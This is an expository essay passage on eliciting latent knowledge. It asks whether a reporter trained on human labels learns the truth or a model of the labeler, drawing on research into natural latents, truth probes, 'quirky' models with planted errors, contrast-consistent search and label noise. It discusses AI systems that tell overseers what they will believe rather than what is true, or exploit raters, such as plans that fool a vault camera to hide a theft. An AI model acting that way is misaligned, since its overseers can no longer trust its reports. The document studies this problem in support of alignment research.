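A translator also requires that the human concept can be worked out from the AI's world model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved when this is guaranteed. A latent variable, or latent, is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. They considered two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same world with different latents, and asked when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

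Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world that both agents can observe. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, though they may disagree about other things. It also assumes that each agent's latent Λ fully explains how the two parts are related, so that they are independent once Λ is known:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies a condition called redundancy, which means that either part of the world is enough to determine it:

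Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about the details of a distant one.

The proof starts with the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share. Bob's latent must contain all of it, because otherwise his latent wouldn't fully explain their relationship. Alice can recover her latent from either part alone, so it consists of shared information and must be in Bob's latent too. For the converse, Bob can use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent. If Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he chooses, then it must be a function of each part separately, which is the redundancy condition.

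The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches give the same median. On average, knowing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, so by the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

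If the location of the diamond is a natural latent for the human, and the AI's latents meet the assumptions, then a map from the AI's world model to the human concept exists. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the map's description is, and it can be long because Bob is free to use *X*₁ as his latent. If *X*₁ is a large amount of raw sensor data, then Alice's latent is a function of it, but computing that function means recognizing the diamond from scratch. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents over which parts of the world, and finding this out is the translator's whole task.

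They also note that natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. In most interesting cases, natural latents are only approximate.

Their reason for expecting simple representations is informal. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain how two parts of the world are related, so a system with limited capacity to pass on information should tend to represent it. They also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A handful of examples carries little information, so babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. A human learner with a human world model therefore needs only a short pointer to a concept, but an AI with a very different world model might need a much longer one.

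### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

If some concepts are natural, networks that learn independently should represent them in similar ways. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence already overwhelming, but notes that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to.

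In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker version of the claim. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes their results, model size and the way researchers combine scores from different layers can inflate measured similarity. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, the trend toward overall similarity largely disappeared, but larger models still agreed increasingly on local neighborhoods, meaning which items are most similar to a given item. Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the way the correction handles layers could itself have removed the overall trend, so they consider the matter open.

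*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using a common similarity score. Untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864, and trained ones scored 0.612. An untrained network has no concept of a diamond, so a high score can come partly from a shared architecture.

Agreement on which inputs belong close together would help a translator, because if a network puts scenes with a diamond near each other, a few labeled examples may be enough to identify the group. But none of these comparisons shows whether a network groups scenes by where the diamond is or by where it appears to be. Two language models could also converge on the same representation of what people say, since both learn from text that people wrote.

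### Reading truth from a network

Probes give more direct evidence about *t*. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the total separates true statements from false ones, researchers call that direction a truth direction.

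Each layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents a word or word fragment with 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe on one layer has 4,096 weights, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The adapters that Binz and colleagues trained to predict human choices took up more than 25,000 times as much. Both figures are only upper limits on the bits needed, and a probe has a much simpler task, giving a single verdict on a short statement. Still, a probe that works shows that, given the network, a translator for some questions fits in far less than a million bits.

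In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested which questions those are. They trained probes at every layer of four language models, on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Other statements were negations, combinations of two facts, counts of the cities in a list that are in a given country, or arithmetic. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

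On tasks that need only one or two facts, probes were almost perfect from the early to middle layers. Truth directions for arithmetic and for counting over five or six cities appeared in much later layers. Probes also transferred much worse to statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues concluded that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model recalls a fact and break down when it has to compute and store intermediate results.

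The choice of layer mattered too. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements in layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated ones, calling almost every true statement false. The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers. The early probes had learned something that matches truth in sentences without "not" and reverses in sentences with it.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether such probes depend on wording by comparing truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with a classifier that uses only the words of each statement. Both were trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The wording classifier was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the probes were right 97% of the time in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the probes detect something more general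 than phrasing.

Probes trained only on "larger than" statements also transferred badly to "smaller than" statements, with 7% accuracy in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. The wording classifier got every test statement wrong. A direction can therefore separate true from false statements in training but represent something other than truth.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies why a network would represent truth, using a one-layer model. Each training sequence makes two claims, and either both are correct or both are random. Representing whether the first is correct helps the network predict the second with the right level of confidence. A truth direction formed in stages during training, and one can form even when all the sequences are true.

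Truth is useful in this toy model because correct statements occur together. In real text, statements by people who share a misconception also occur together, so the same mechanism could lead a network to represent what a group of people believes. The standard datasets can't distinguish these possibilities, because people know the answers. A probe that tracks truth and one that tracks what a well-informed person would say get the same score on whether Paris is in France.

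### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is not

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose outputs can differ from the truth. They trained a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition questions, for example, a model given Bob's name learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

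The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's questions alone. On these questions, the correct answer always matches what the model is about to output, so a probe can score well by detecting either one. Applying the probe to Bob's questions shows which one it detects. The same ambiguity exists between the translator and the model of the labeler.

They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

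gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's questions, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels for his own questions. A result of 100% means that the probe predicts the correct labels for Bob's questions as well as a probe can for Alice's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, it was trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluated on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It still recovered 75%, with an average score of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

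When both fits were available and the training labels couldn't separate them, the probes usually found the truth, most consistently in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommended using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as at its best layer.

The difference between layers fits the pointer argument. A language model has to produce Bob's wrong answer at the end, so its last layers contain a variable for that answer, which a probe can point to directly. In the middle layers, the model may have computed the correct answer but not yet applied Bob's error, so the correct answer is easier to find.

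The setup favored the translator in some respects. The models had learned about the world before they learned Bob's errors, and they still gave correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, so representing the truth remained useful on these same questions. The researchers also added the errors through small adapters. When they retrained all the parameters instead, the best method's recovery in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (both figures exclude the largest model). Nobody would train the vault's predictor to answer questions about the diamond correctly, so it might represent the answer in a form that is harder to extract.

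### A probe that finds Alice's opinion

The probes in the 89% and 75% results learned from correct labels. Other researchers have tried to find truth directions without labels, because hard questions may not have reliable ones. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that these methods can instead find a direction that represents someone's opinion.

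They examined contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Burns and colleagues had introduced. For each question, CCS feeds the model one version with the answer "yes" and another with the answer "no". It looks for a probe whose probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for the two versions add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. To rule out a probe that always outputs one half, it also rewards confidence. The training loss for each question is:

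(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy these conditions, although Burns and colleagues had reasoned that few features of a language model other than its knowledge would. Let *h* be 1 if a question contains the word "banana" and 0 if it doesn't, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is zero because the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero because one of the probabilities is always zero. This probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, even though it detects only whether the question contains "banana".

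The theorem shows that such probes exist, and the experiments show that CCS can find them. In one experiment, the researchers added a sentence to each movie review giving Alice's view of it, chosen at random to be positive or negative. They told the model that Alice is an expert whom everyone copies. In the language model Chinchilla 70B, CCS and two other label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive.

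In a subtler experiment, the model had to classify the topics of texts after seeing examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Her opinion about the new text was never given. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. The two other methods were mostly right about companies.

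The researchers caution that a probe in the movie experiment could get the same results without representing Alice's beliefs, by checking whether her word "positive" or "negative" matches the word in the proposed answer. But they expect capable models to represent the views of many people and groups, because doing so helps predict text, and those views would pass any consistency test that knowledge passes.

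A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments. The labels differed from Alice's opinion where she was wrong, so a probe that predicted her opinion would have fit them worse. The hard cases in the vault have no such labels.

Mallen and colleagues found that CCS depends heavily on which questions it learns from. When it learned from Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones and rarely followed the model's output. When it learned from all the questions, including Bob's, recovery fell to 15%. Both sets of experiments show that a linear probe can read either the truth or a particular person's answer from the same activations. A short translator is therefore not enough, because the labeler model may be just as short.

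### Which fit is shorter under which conditions

The table below extends the toy example of the guard, so its lengths are invented. A natural concept takes 20 bits to locate and an unnatural one takes 300. A narrow set of questions involves one concept and a broad set involves 100.

The fifth row is the least certain, because a different choice of code could eliminate the 20-bit difference. The rows for broad questions assume that the translator has to locate every concept separately. A translator that could reuse what the world model already represents about language might be about as short as the labeler model.

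| Is the labeler already modeled? | Is the concept natural? | Questions | Translator | Labeler model | Shorter fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Narrow | 20 bits | 5,000 bits | Translator |
| No | Yes | Broad | 2,000 bits | 5,000 bits | Translator |
| No | No | Narrow | 300 bits | 5,000 bits | Translator |
| No | No | Broad | 30,000 bits | 5,000 bits | Labeler model |
| Yes | Yes | Narrow | 20 bits | 40 bits | Translator |
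| Yes | Yes | Broad | 2,000 bits | 40 bits | Labeler model |
| Yes | No | Narrow | 300 bits | 40 bits | Labeler model |
| Yes | No | Broad | 30,000 bits | 40 bits | Labeler model |

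## What do the labeler's mistakes change?

Length alone decides between the two models only when every label is correct. If some labels are wrong, a translator scores worse because it answers those examples correctly. Christiano gave this as a second reason, besides simplicity, to expect labeler models. He concluded that if designers keep collecting data indefinitely, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will eventually produce a labeler model, however strongly the learning procedure favors the translator at first.

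How much data this takes depends on how predictable the mistakes are.

### How many labels outweigh a longer description?

Simplicity and fit can both be measured in bits. The total for a hypothesis is the length of its description plus the number of bits needed to record the labels with its help. If a hypothesis gives a label probability *p*, recording that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a surprising label takes more bits than an expected one. Under a simplicity prior, the hypothesis with the lowest total is also the most probable one given the data.

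Suppose the labels are yes or no, and the labeler is wrong at rate *e*. The translator predicts the correct answer and allows for mistakes at the same rate in every case. Its average cost per label is:

*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

The labeler model does better if it can tell in which cases the labeler is likely to be wrong. Let *s* be the number of bits it saves per label on average. After *n* labels, the totals are:

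cost of translator = *L*(translator | *W*) + *n* × *H*(*e*)

cost of labeler model = *L*(labeler model | *W*) + *n* × (*H*(*e*) − *s*)

The labeler model therefore has the lower total once

*n* > (*L*(labeler model | *W*) − *L*(translator | *W*)) / *s*

Suppose the labeler model takes 50,000 more bits than the translator and the labeler is wrong 5% of the time, so *H*(*e*) is 0.286 bits. Suppose also that all the mistakes fall in a recognizable tenth of the cases, where the labeler is wrong half the time. In 100 typical labels, the translator needs 4.32 bits for each of the 5 wrong ones and 0.074 bits for each of the 95 right ones, or 28.6 bits in total. The labeler model needs one bit for each of the 10 difficult cases, where it can only give even odds, and none for the rest. That is 18.6 fewer bits per 100 labels, so *s* is 0.186.

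| How predictable the mistakes are | Bits saved per label (*s*) | Labels before the labeler model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 0.286 | About 175,000 |
| All in a recognizable tenth of the cases | 0.186 | About 269,000 |
| Slightly (a tenth of the uncertainty removed) | 0.029 | About 1.7 million |
| Not at all | 0 | Never |

The saving in the third row requires only a weak pattern in the labeler's mistakes. The labeler model would save nearly that much if it could split the cases into two halves with error rates of 9% and 1%.

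An ideal learner switches abruptly to the labeler model. In the second row, every 100 labels past the crossover multiply the odds in favor of that model by about 400,000.

If the labeler makes fewer mistakes, the crossover comes later, but it still comes. At an error rate of 1%, the labeler model saves at most 0.081 bits per label, so it needs at least 619,000 labels to reach the crossover. At 0.1%, it needs at least 4.4 million. Random errors give the labeler model no advantage, however common they are.

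All of this assumes that the labeler model starts out longer. In the toy example, a reporter that had to build its own model of the guard needed 4,700 bits more than the translator. It would save 0.186 bits per label, so it would make up the difference after about 25,000 labels. If the reporter only needs a pointer to an existing model of the guard, the labeler model is shorter from the start, and the guard's mistakes add to its advantage.

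A translator with exceptions is a third hypothesis, between the other two. Suppose the guard reports an empty pedestal whenever glare hides the diamond. A rule such as "answer no if there is glare on the pedestal" might take 500 bits, and adding it to the translator accounts for those mistaken labels as well as a full model of the guard would. The patched translator repeats the guard's mistake about glare but still gives the right answer when a thief hacks the camera. If a full model takes 50,000 extra bits, it is shorter than the patched translator only when the guard has more than about 100 such habits, or when the habits have a common cause shorter to describe than the list.

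### Are human errors predictable?

In a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictive explanation of their answers will therefore predict the errors too, and he regards this as a fact about the answers that holds for any learner. This means that *s* in the formula above is greater than zero.

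Errors that can be described "compactly" also favor the patched translator, because each takes few bits to add as an exception. Yudkowsky's claim is a reason to expect a learner to reproduce human errors, but the learner needn't model a human to do so.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) is a written dialogue about this claim. A reward model learns to predict human ratings so that it can grade another system. Eli Tyre asked why it would be catastrophic for such a model to be slightly off in a predictable direction. Wentworth replied that this would be fine if the model were only slightly off in every situation. He thought human ratings are very far from what people want in many situations, and that calling this "bias" makes it sound too mild.

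One of his everyday examples was a trip to a theme park, where waiting in line takes up 95% of the time but only about 30% of what he remembers. A rating from memory will give too little weight to the lines, and a learner with data on the actual waiting times could predict the error. A commenter suggested another example, which was to ask people the most they would spend to save one child from leukemia. The commenter wrote that most people will say there is no limit, though that obviously can't be the right answer.

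Tyre wondered whether a learner given a trillion descriptions of happy and unhappy situations could learn the concept of happiness well enough to leave no important detail open. Wentworth agreed that the AI would probably have such a concept, and thought it could get one without any labels. But he expected training on ratings to direct the AI toward its concept of the rating process, because acting on that concept earns more reward wherever the two differ.

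More examples help Tyre's case if the ratings are accurate, because they rule out other concepts that happen to fit. If the ratings contain predictable mistakes, more examples also add evidence for the rating process, at *s* bits per label.

Tyre then asked whether omniscient raters would solve the problem. Wentworth said they roughly would, though training still wouldn't determine whether the AI wanted happy humans or ratings that indicate happy humans. Other factors, such as a preference for simplicity, would have to settle that. With ordinary raters, the two targets differ during training, and selection favors the ratings.

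Wentworth also pointed out that Yudkowsky's prediction of death is conditional on a system optimizing hard for the ratings people give. Whether training on labeled examples produces such a system is a separate question.

Some commenters disputed how bad hard optimization would be. One of them, who had proved theorems on the subject with a colleague, treated a rating as the sum of true value and an error. If value and error are independent, and extremes are more common in value than in error, picking the highest-rated options still yields a great deal of true value. Another commenter objected that the two typically aren't independent when a measure goes wrong. In the vault example, plans that fool the camera get high ratings by hiding a theft.

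### Training on mostly random labels

The main evidence against Yudkowsky's claim is that neural networks can learn well despite bad labels. Critics asked why biased ratings would reduce performance more than slightly if a network can learn to recognize digits from labels that are mostly random.

The classic result comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added up to 100 randomly labeled examples for each correctly labeled one. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so at the highest noise level about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, and each wrong digit received about 10. A small convolutional network, a design suited to images, still recognized 91% of new digits.

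They got similar results on harder collections of images, though at lower noise levels. Accuracy on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 stayed above 85% with 10 random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, the correct category was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time with 5 random labels per clean one. Larger networks generally tolerated noise better. Accuracy for the simplest network they tried on the digits fell to 40% at the highest noise level.

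The mathematics explains why random labels do so little harm. With *m* classes and *α* random labels for each clean one, the average training loss over a very large batch is proportional to

−log *p*(true class) − (*α* / *m*) × Σ log *p*(*k*)

where the sum runs over all classes *k*. The second term pushes the network toward giving every class the same probability, without favoring any wrong class. The true class therefore remains the most probable. Rolnick and colleagues describe the noise as weakening the training signal without changing its direction. The cost is a need for more data. With 10 random labels per clean one, the network needed 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits, and with 50 it needed 10,000.

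They also tested noise in which some wrong digits were more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. In one version, the more common wrong digits were those that networks most often confuse with the true digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim replied that this kind of noise does not test it. The correct label was always at least tied for the most common, whereas his claim concerns cases where people usually give the wrong answer. A network trained on such cases would learn the wrong answer, and the sharp loss of accuracy as the correct label neared a tie fits this prediction. Critics answered that often giving a digit the same wrong label is also an error that can be described compactly, yet it barely affected the results.

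Both observations follow from how researchers score a network. It learns a probability for each label, but accuracy depends only on the most probable one. If a fifth of the 1s in the training data are labeled "7", a well-trained network gives "7" a probability of about 20% when shown a 1. Its top answer is still "1", so it counts as correct even though it has learned the labelers' error. The labeler model in the earlier illustration also won by giving even odds in the difficult cases, and it never rated the wrong answer as more likely. A labeler model's top answer is wrong only when it predicts that the labeler is more likely to be wrong than right.

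The noise in these experiments could depend on the digit but not on the particular image. A labeler who misreads every seven with a crossbar might be wrong about only 5% of sevens, so the correct label would still be by far the most common for sevens overall. But every seven with a crossbar would be mislabeled, and a network can detect the crossbar, so it could learn the error. Rolnick and colleagues didn't test errors of this kind, and they cautioned that their results apply only to noise not chosen by an adversary.

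### The mistakes people make with real images

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected real human labeling errors to compare with artificial ones. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles whose correct labels were already known. Three workers labeled each image, and about 18% of their labels were wrong. A majority vote cut the error rate to 9%. The researchers also built a "worst" set, which used a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers had given one. Its error rate was 40%.

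Many of the errors depended on the image's category. Workers often confused trucks with automobiles, for example, and they chose "automobile" more often than "truck" and "horse" more often than "deer". To find out whether the errors also depended on the individual image, Wei and colleagues used a trained network to sort the pictures in each category into five groups of similar images, then compared how often workers gave each wrong label in each group. Workers made different mistakes on some groups of deer than on others. The researchers repeated the comparison with artificial errors that had the same overall rates for each category. The human errors differed from the artificial ones far more than would be expected by chance (*p* = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶).

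That figure shows that the dependence is real but not how strong it is. The error rates give some indication. If the three workers had made their mistakes independently, all three would have labeled about 56% of the images correctly. The actual share was about 60%, so errors clustered on certain images, but only moderately. All three gave the same wrong label to about 0.5% of images, or roughly 240.

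The effect on training was larger than one might expect from this. The table shows the accuracy on new images of a network trained in the standard way on labels with either human errors or artificial errors that had the same rates for each category. With entirely correct labels, the network's accuracy was 92.9%.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with matched artificial errors |
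|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| "Worst" set | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

At the lowest error rate, artificial errors lowered the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and human errors lowered it by about five. With majority labels, human errors were about six times as harmful as artificial ones, compared with about four times with one worker's labels. The larger ratio makes sense if voting removes mostly random slips and leaves the mistakes that several people make about the same picture.

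The network also learned more readily to predict wrong training labels with over 95% confidence when the errors were human. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. An error shared by many similar images is easier to learn than one scattered at random, as expected if *s* is positive.

These results don't show that the network modeled the workers. It could have learned that certain blurry deer count as horses, as a patched translator would. It was also right more often than the individual workers whose labels it learned from, so it didn't simply reproduce their answers. Human errors also don't always do much more harm than artificial ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, they lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more. On CIFAR-10, one training method designed for noisy labels did slightly better with human errors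 than with artificial ones.

Some of the errors in CIFAR-100 are also debatable. Several pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man", which is equally true. A network that learns to answer "man" has learned which object people consider the subject of a photograph. It's unclear whether that is part of the intended concept or a mistake about it.

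### Recognizing who wrote the question

Networks can also learn the habits of particular people. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three collections of language problems written by paid workers, a few of whom had written a large share of each collection. They trained BERT, a language model then close to the state of the art, with and without a code identifying each example's author.

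The code improved accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, which contains science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, which contains everyday reasoning questions, but that improvement could have been chance. Knowing the author therefore helped predict the answer on at least two of the datasets, although the author's identity has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct.

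BERT could often identify an example's author from the text alone. Missed and false identifications both lowered its score, and a perfect score was 1. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for one person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. It scored below 0.5 for the writers of MNLI, which has far more examples and authors.

To see whether the model relied on such habits, Geva and colleagues tested it on questions from writers whose work it hadn't seen. On OpenBookQA, the model was less accurate for all five groups of new writers than on a random selection of questions, by up to 23 percentage points. Results on the other two collections were mixed. The new writers' questions might have been harder, so the researchers ran a further test with the most productive writers, moving 10–30% of one writer's questions into the training data while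 keeping its total size the same. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model hadn't previously learned the writer's habits.

These workers wrote both the questions and the answers, so the text the model read contained their style. The guard in the vault doesn't make the footage he labels, and the footage need not reveal who he is. The experiment is therefore better evidence that networks use personal habits when the input contains them than that networks can infer a labeler's mistakes from the scene.

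### Labels too poor to reveal the labeler

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth described how poor data might help a learner pick up the intended concept instead of a model of the labeler. He imagined a learner that first learns to predict the world without labels and forms a simple representation of human values along the way. It then trains on human feedback, which reflects those values imperfectly. If the feedback is noisy enough, it is consistent with both the values and the process that produced it. The learner can then score well with the representation it already has, and it may never learn that modeling the feedback process would score better.

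For this to work, the data must be good enough to indicate the values but too poor to reveal how people produced the feedback. Wentworth thought there might be no such level of data quality.

The learner favors the intended concept within a window that starts at the number of labels needed to identify the concept and ends at the crossover, where the learner starts to favor the labeler model. With errors at rate *e*, a yes-or-no label carries at most 1 − *H*(*e*) bits of information about the concept, which is 0.714 bits at an error rate of 5%. If identifying the concept takes 10,000 bits, the learner needs at least 14,000 labels. If the labeler model takes 50,000 bits more than the concept and saves 0.186 bits per label, the window runs from about 14,000 to 269,000 labels.

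Additional random errors would widen this window. Suppose someone flips 30% of the labels at random, on top of the labeler's own mistakes. Each label then carries less information about the concept, but the labeler's pattern of mistakes becomes even harder to detect, and *s* falls to about 0.011. The window now runs from about 105,000 to 4.5 million labels. Its upper end is about 43 times its lower end, up from 19 times, so Wentworth's idea works in this example.

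If the labeler model is as short as the translator or shorter, however, an ideal learner would never prefer the translator, whatever the noise level. By Christiano's figures, the labeler model is 9,000 bits shorter, so the learner would prefer it even before seeing any mistakes.

Wentworth thought most of the training objectives people use are so far from human values that even a little data would show the difference. Developers might still find a workable objective by trying many and keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. But then they are selecting systems for how they appear to humans, which repeats the original problem in the developers' own choices. He expected the approach to fail mainly in this way, by producing systems that seem to work but don't.

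He gave the whole approach about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These estimates account for the possibility that the learner never forms a simple representation of values.

### Mistakes the learner can't recognize

The saving *s* depends on the learner as well as the labeler. A tired guard may make most of his mistakes after 3 a.m., but the learner can't use that pattern if nothing in the footage reveals the time. For this learner, the mistakes are random and give the labeler model no advantage. If the designers add the time to the input, the same mistakes start to give the labeler model an advantage.

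A mistake favors the labeler model only if the learner represents the truth and can also predict that the labeler will miss it. Suppose a thief leaves a replica so good that neither the guard nor the predictor's world model distinguishes it from the diamond. The guard wrongly answers that the diamond is there. The translator and the labeler model both output the same answer, so the mistake doesn't favor either of them.

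Near the end of his dialogue with Wentworth, Tyre asked whether people's ratings would be safe to train on if they could find out everything the AI knows, even though they would still be ignorant of many other things. Wentworth said maybe, depending on what the AI ended up thinking about, because people can't check for consequences that the AI never considers. He added that training might also select for fixed habits that exploit the raters without the AI reasoning about them. And with that much access to the AI's internals, he thought it would be rather silly to rely on ratings at all.

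A more capable learner may recognize more of the labeler's mistakes, which would raise *s* and make the crossover come earlier even if the labels stay the same. Minor mistakes can cause this. If the guard's errors about glare and shadows are varied enough that a full model of him is the simpler way to fit the labels, the reporter will also answer as he would in cases where the camera has been hacked, even if the training data contain no such cases.

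## Which fit does actual training choose?

A simplicity prior compares whole hypotheses by the length of their descriptions, while gradient descent only adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training labels. Description length predicts which fit training produces only if gradient descent happens to favor fits with short descriptions.

### Distance from the starting weights

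In Christiano's approximation, gradient descent looks for weights *θ* that fit the labels and stay close to the starting weights *θ*₀. The matching bell-curve prior, also called a Gaussian prior, converts distance into bits:

log₂ *P*(*θ*) = constant − ‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖² / (2*σ*² ln 2)

Here *σ* is the width of the bell curve.

For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs *θ*₁*x*₁ + *θ*₂*x*₂, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the correct output 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit. If the weights start at (0, 0), every step of gradient descent moves them in the direction (1, 2), so training ends at (1, 2), the fit closest to the start. Gradient descent on squared error finds the fit closest to the starting weights for any model whose output is linear in its weights. Large networks aren't linear in their weights, so this description is approximate for them, and it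 works best when training moves the weights only slightly.

The weights (0, 2.5) also fit, and they arguably have a shorter description because they ignore the first input. But their squared distance from the start is 6.25, compared with 5 for (1, 2), because squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones. So even in a model this small, the fit closest to the start can differ from the one with the shortest description. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the changes would reverse the ranking, at 2.5 against 3. Christiano remarked that the reasoning behind his training scheme suits this kind of penalty better.

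The number of bits also depends on *σ*. If *σ* is 1, the Gaussian prior favors (1, 2) over (0, 2.5) by 0.9 bits, which is less than two to one. If *σ* is 0.1, it favors the same fit by 90 bits. One commenter on Christiano's proposal asked why moving one unit through the space of weights should count as one unit of information. Another replied that developers in effect choose the conversion rate when they decide how strongly to penalize large weights, and that they usually find a workable value by trial and error.

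### Drawing weights at random

The first commenter also objected that gradient descent doesn't pick hypotheses from a list and throw out the failures. The commenter accepted that counting bits makes sense for rejection sampling, which draws random weights repeatedly until a set fits the labels.

Under rejection sampling, each fit *h* has a volume *V*(*h*), the share of random weight settings that compute it. The probability of ending with a labeler model or a translator is proportional to its volume, so −log₂ *V*(*h*) replaces description length. A fit that needs 30 weights to lie in the correct half of their range and leaves the others free has a volume of 2^−30, and one that needs 40 such weights is 1,024 times rarer.

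The objection then becomes an experimental question of whether gradient descent produces the same kinds of networks as rejection sampling would. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines the volume hypothesis as the claim that, apart from training error, relative volume is the main factor determining which networks gradient descent produces.

For bit counts to predict which fit training chooses, simple functions must also fill large volumes of weight space. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports evidence that they do in small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, nearly all of them complex. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one computed. The probability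 of a function fell roughly as 2^−*K*, where *K* measures the complexity of its list of 128 outputs. This is close to the form of a simplicity prior, and it holds before any training.

Other experiments compared fits that, like the two reporters, agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Researchers trained one network on a dataset and another on the same dataset plus extra examples with wrong labels. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that volume can explain why ordinary training on the original data never produces networks like the second. This is only limited evidence that training would choose the translator. A network may need many additional weights to store a set of wrong labels, but a labeler model differs from the translator in a regular way, so it could have a much larger volume.

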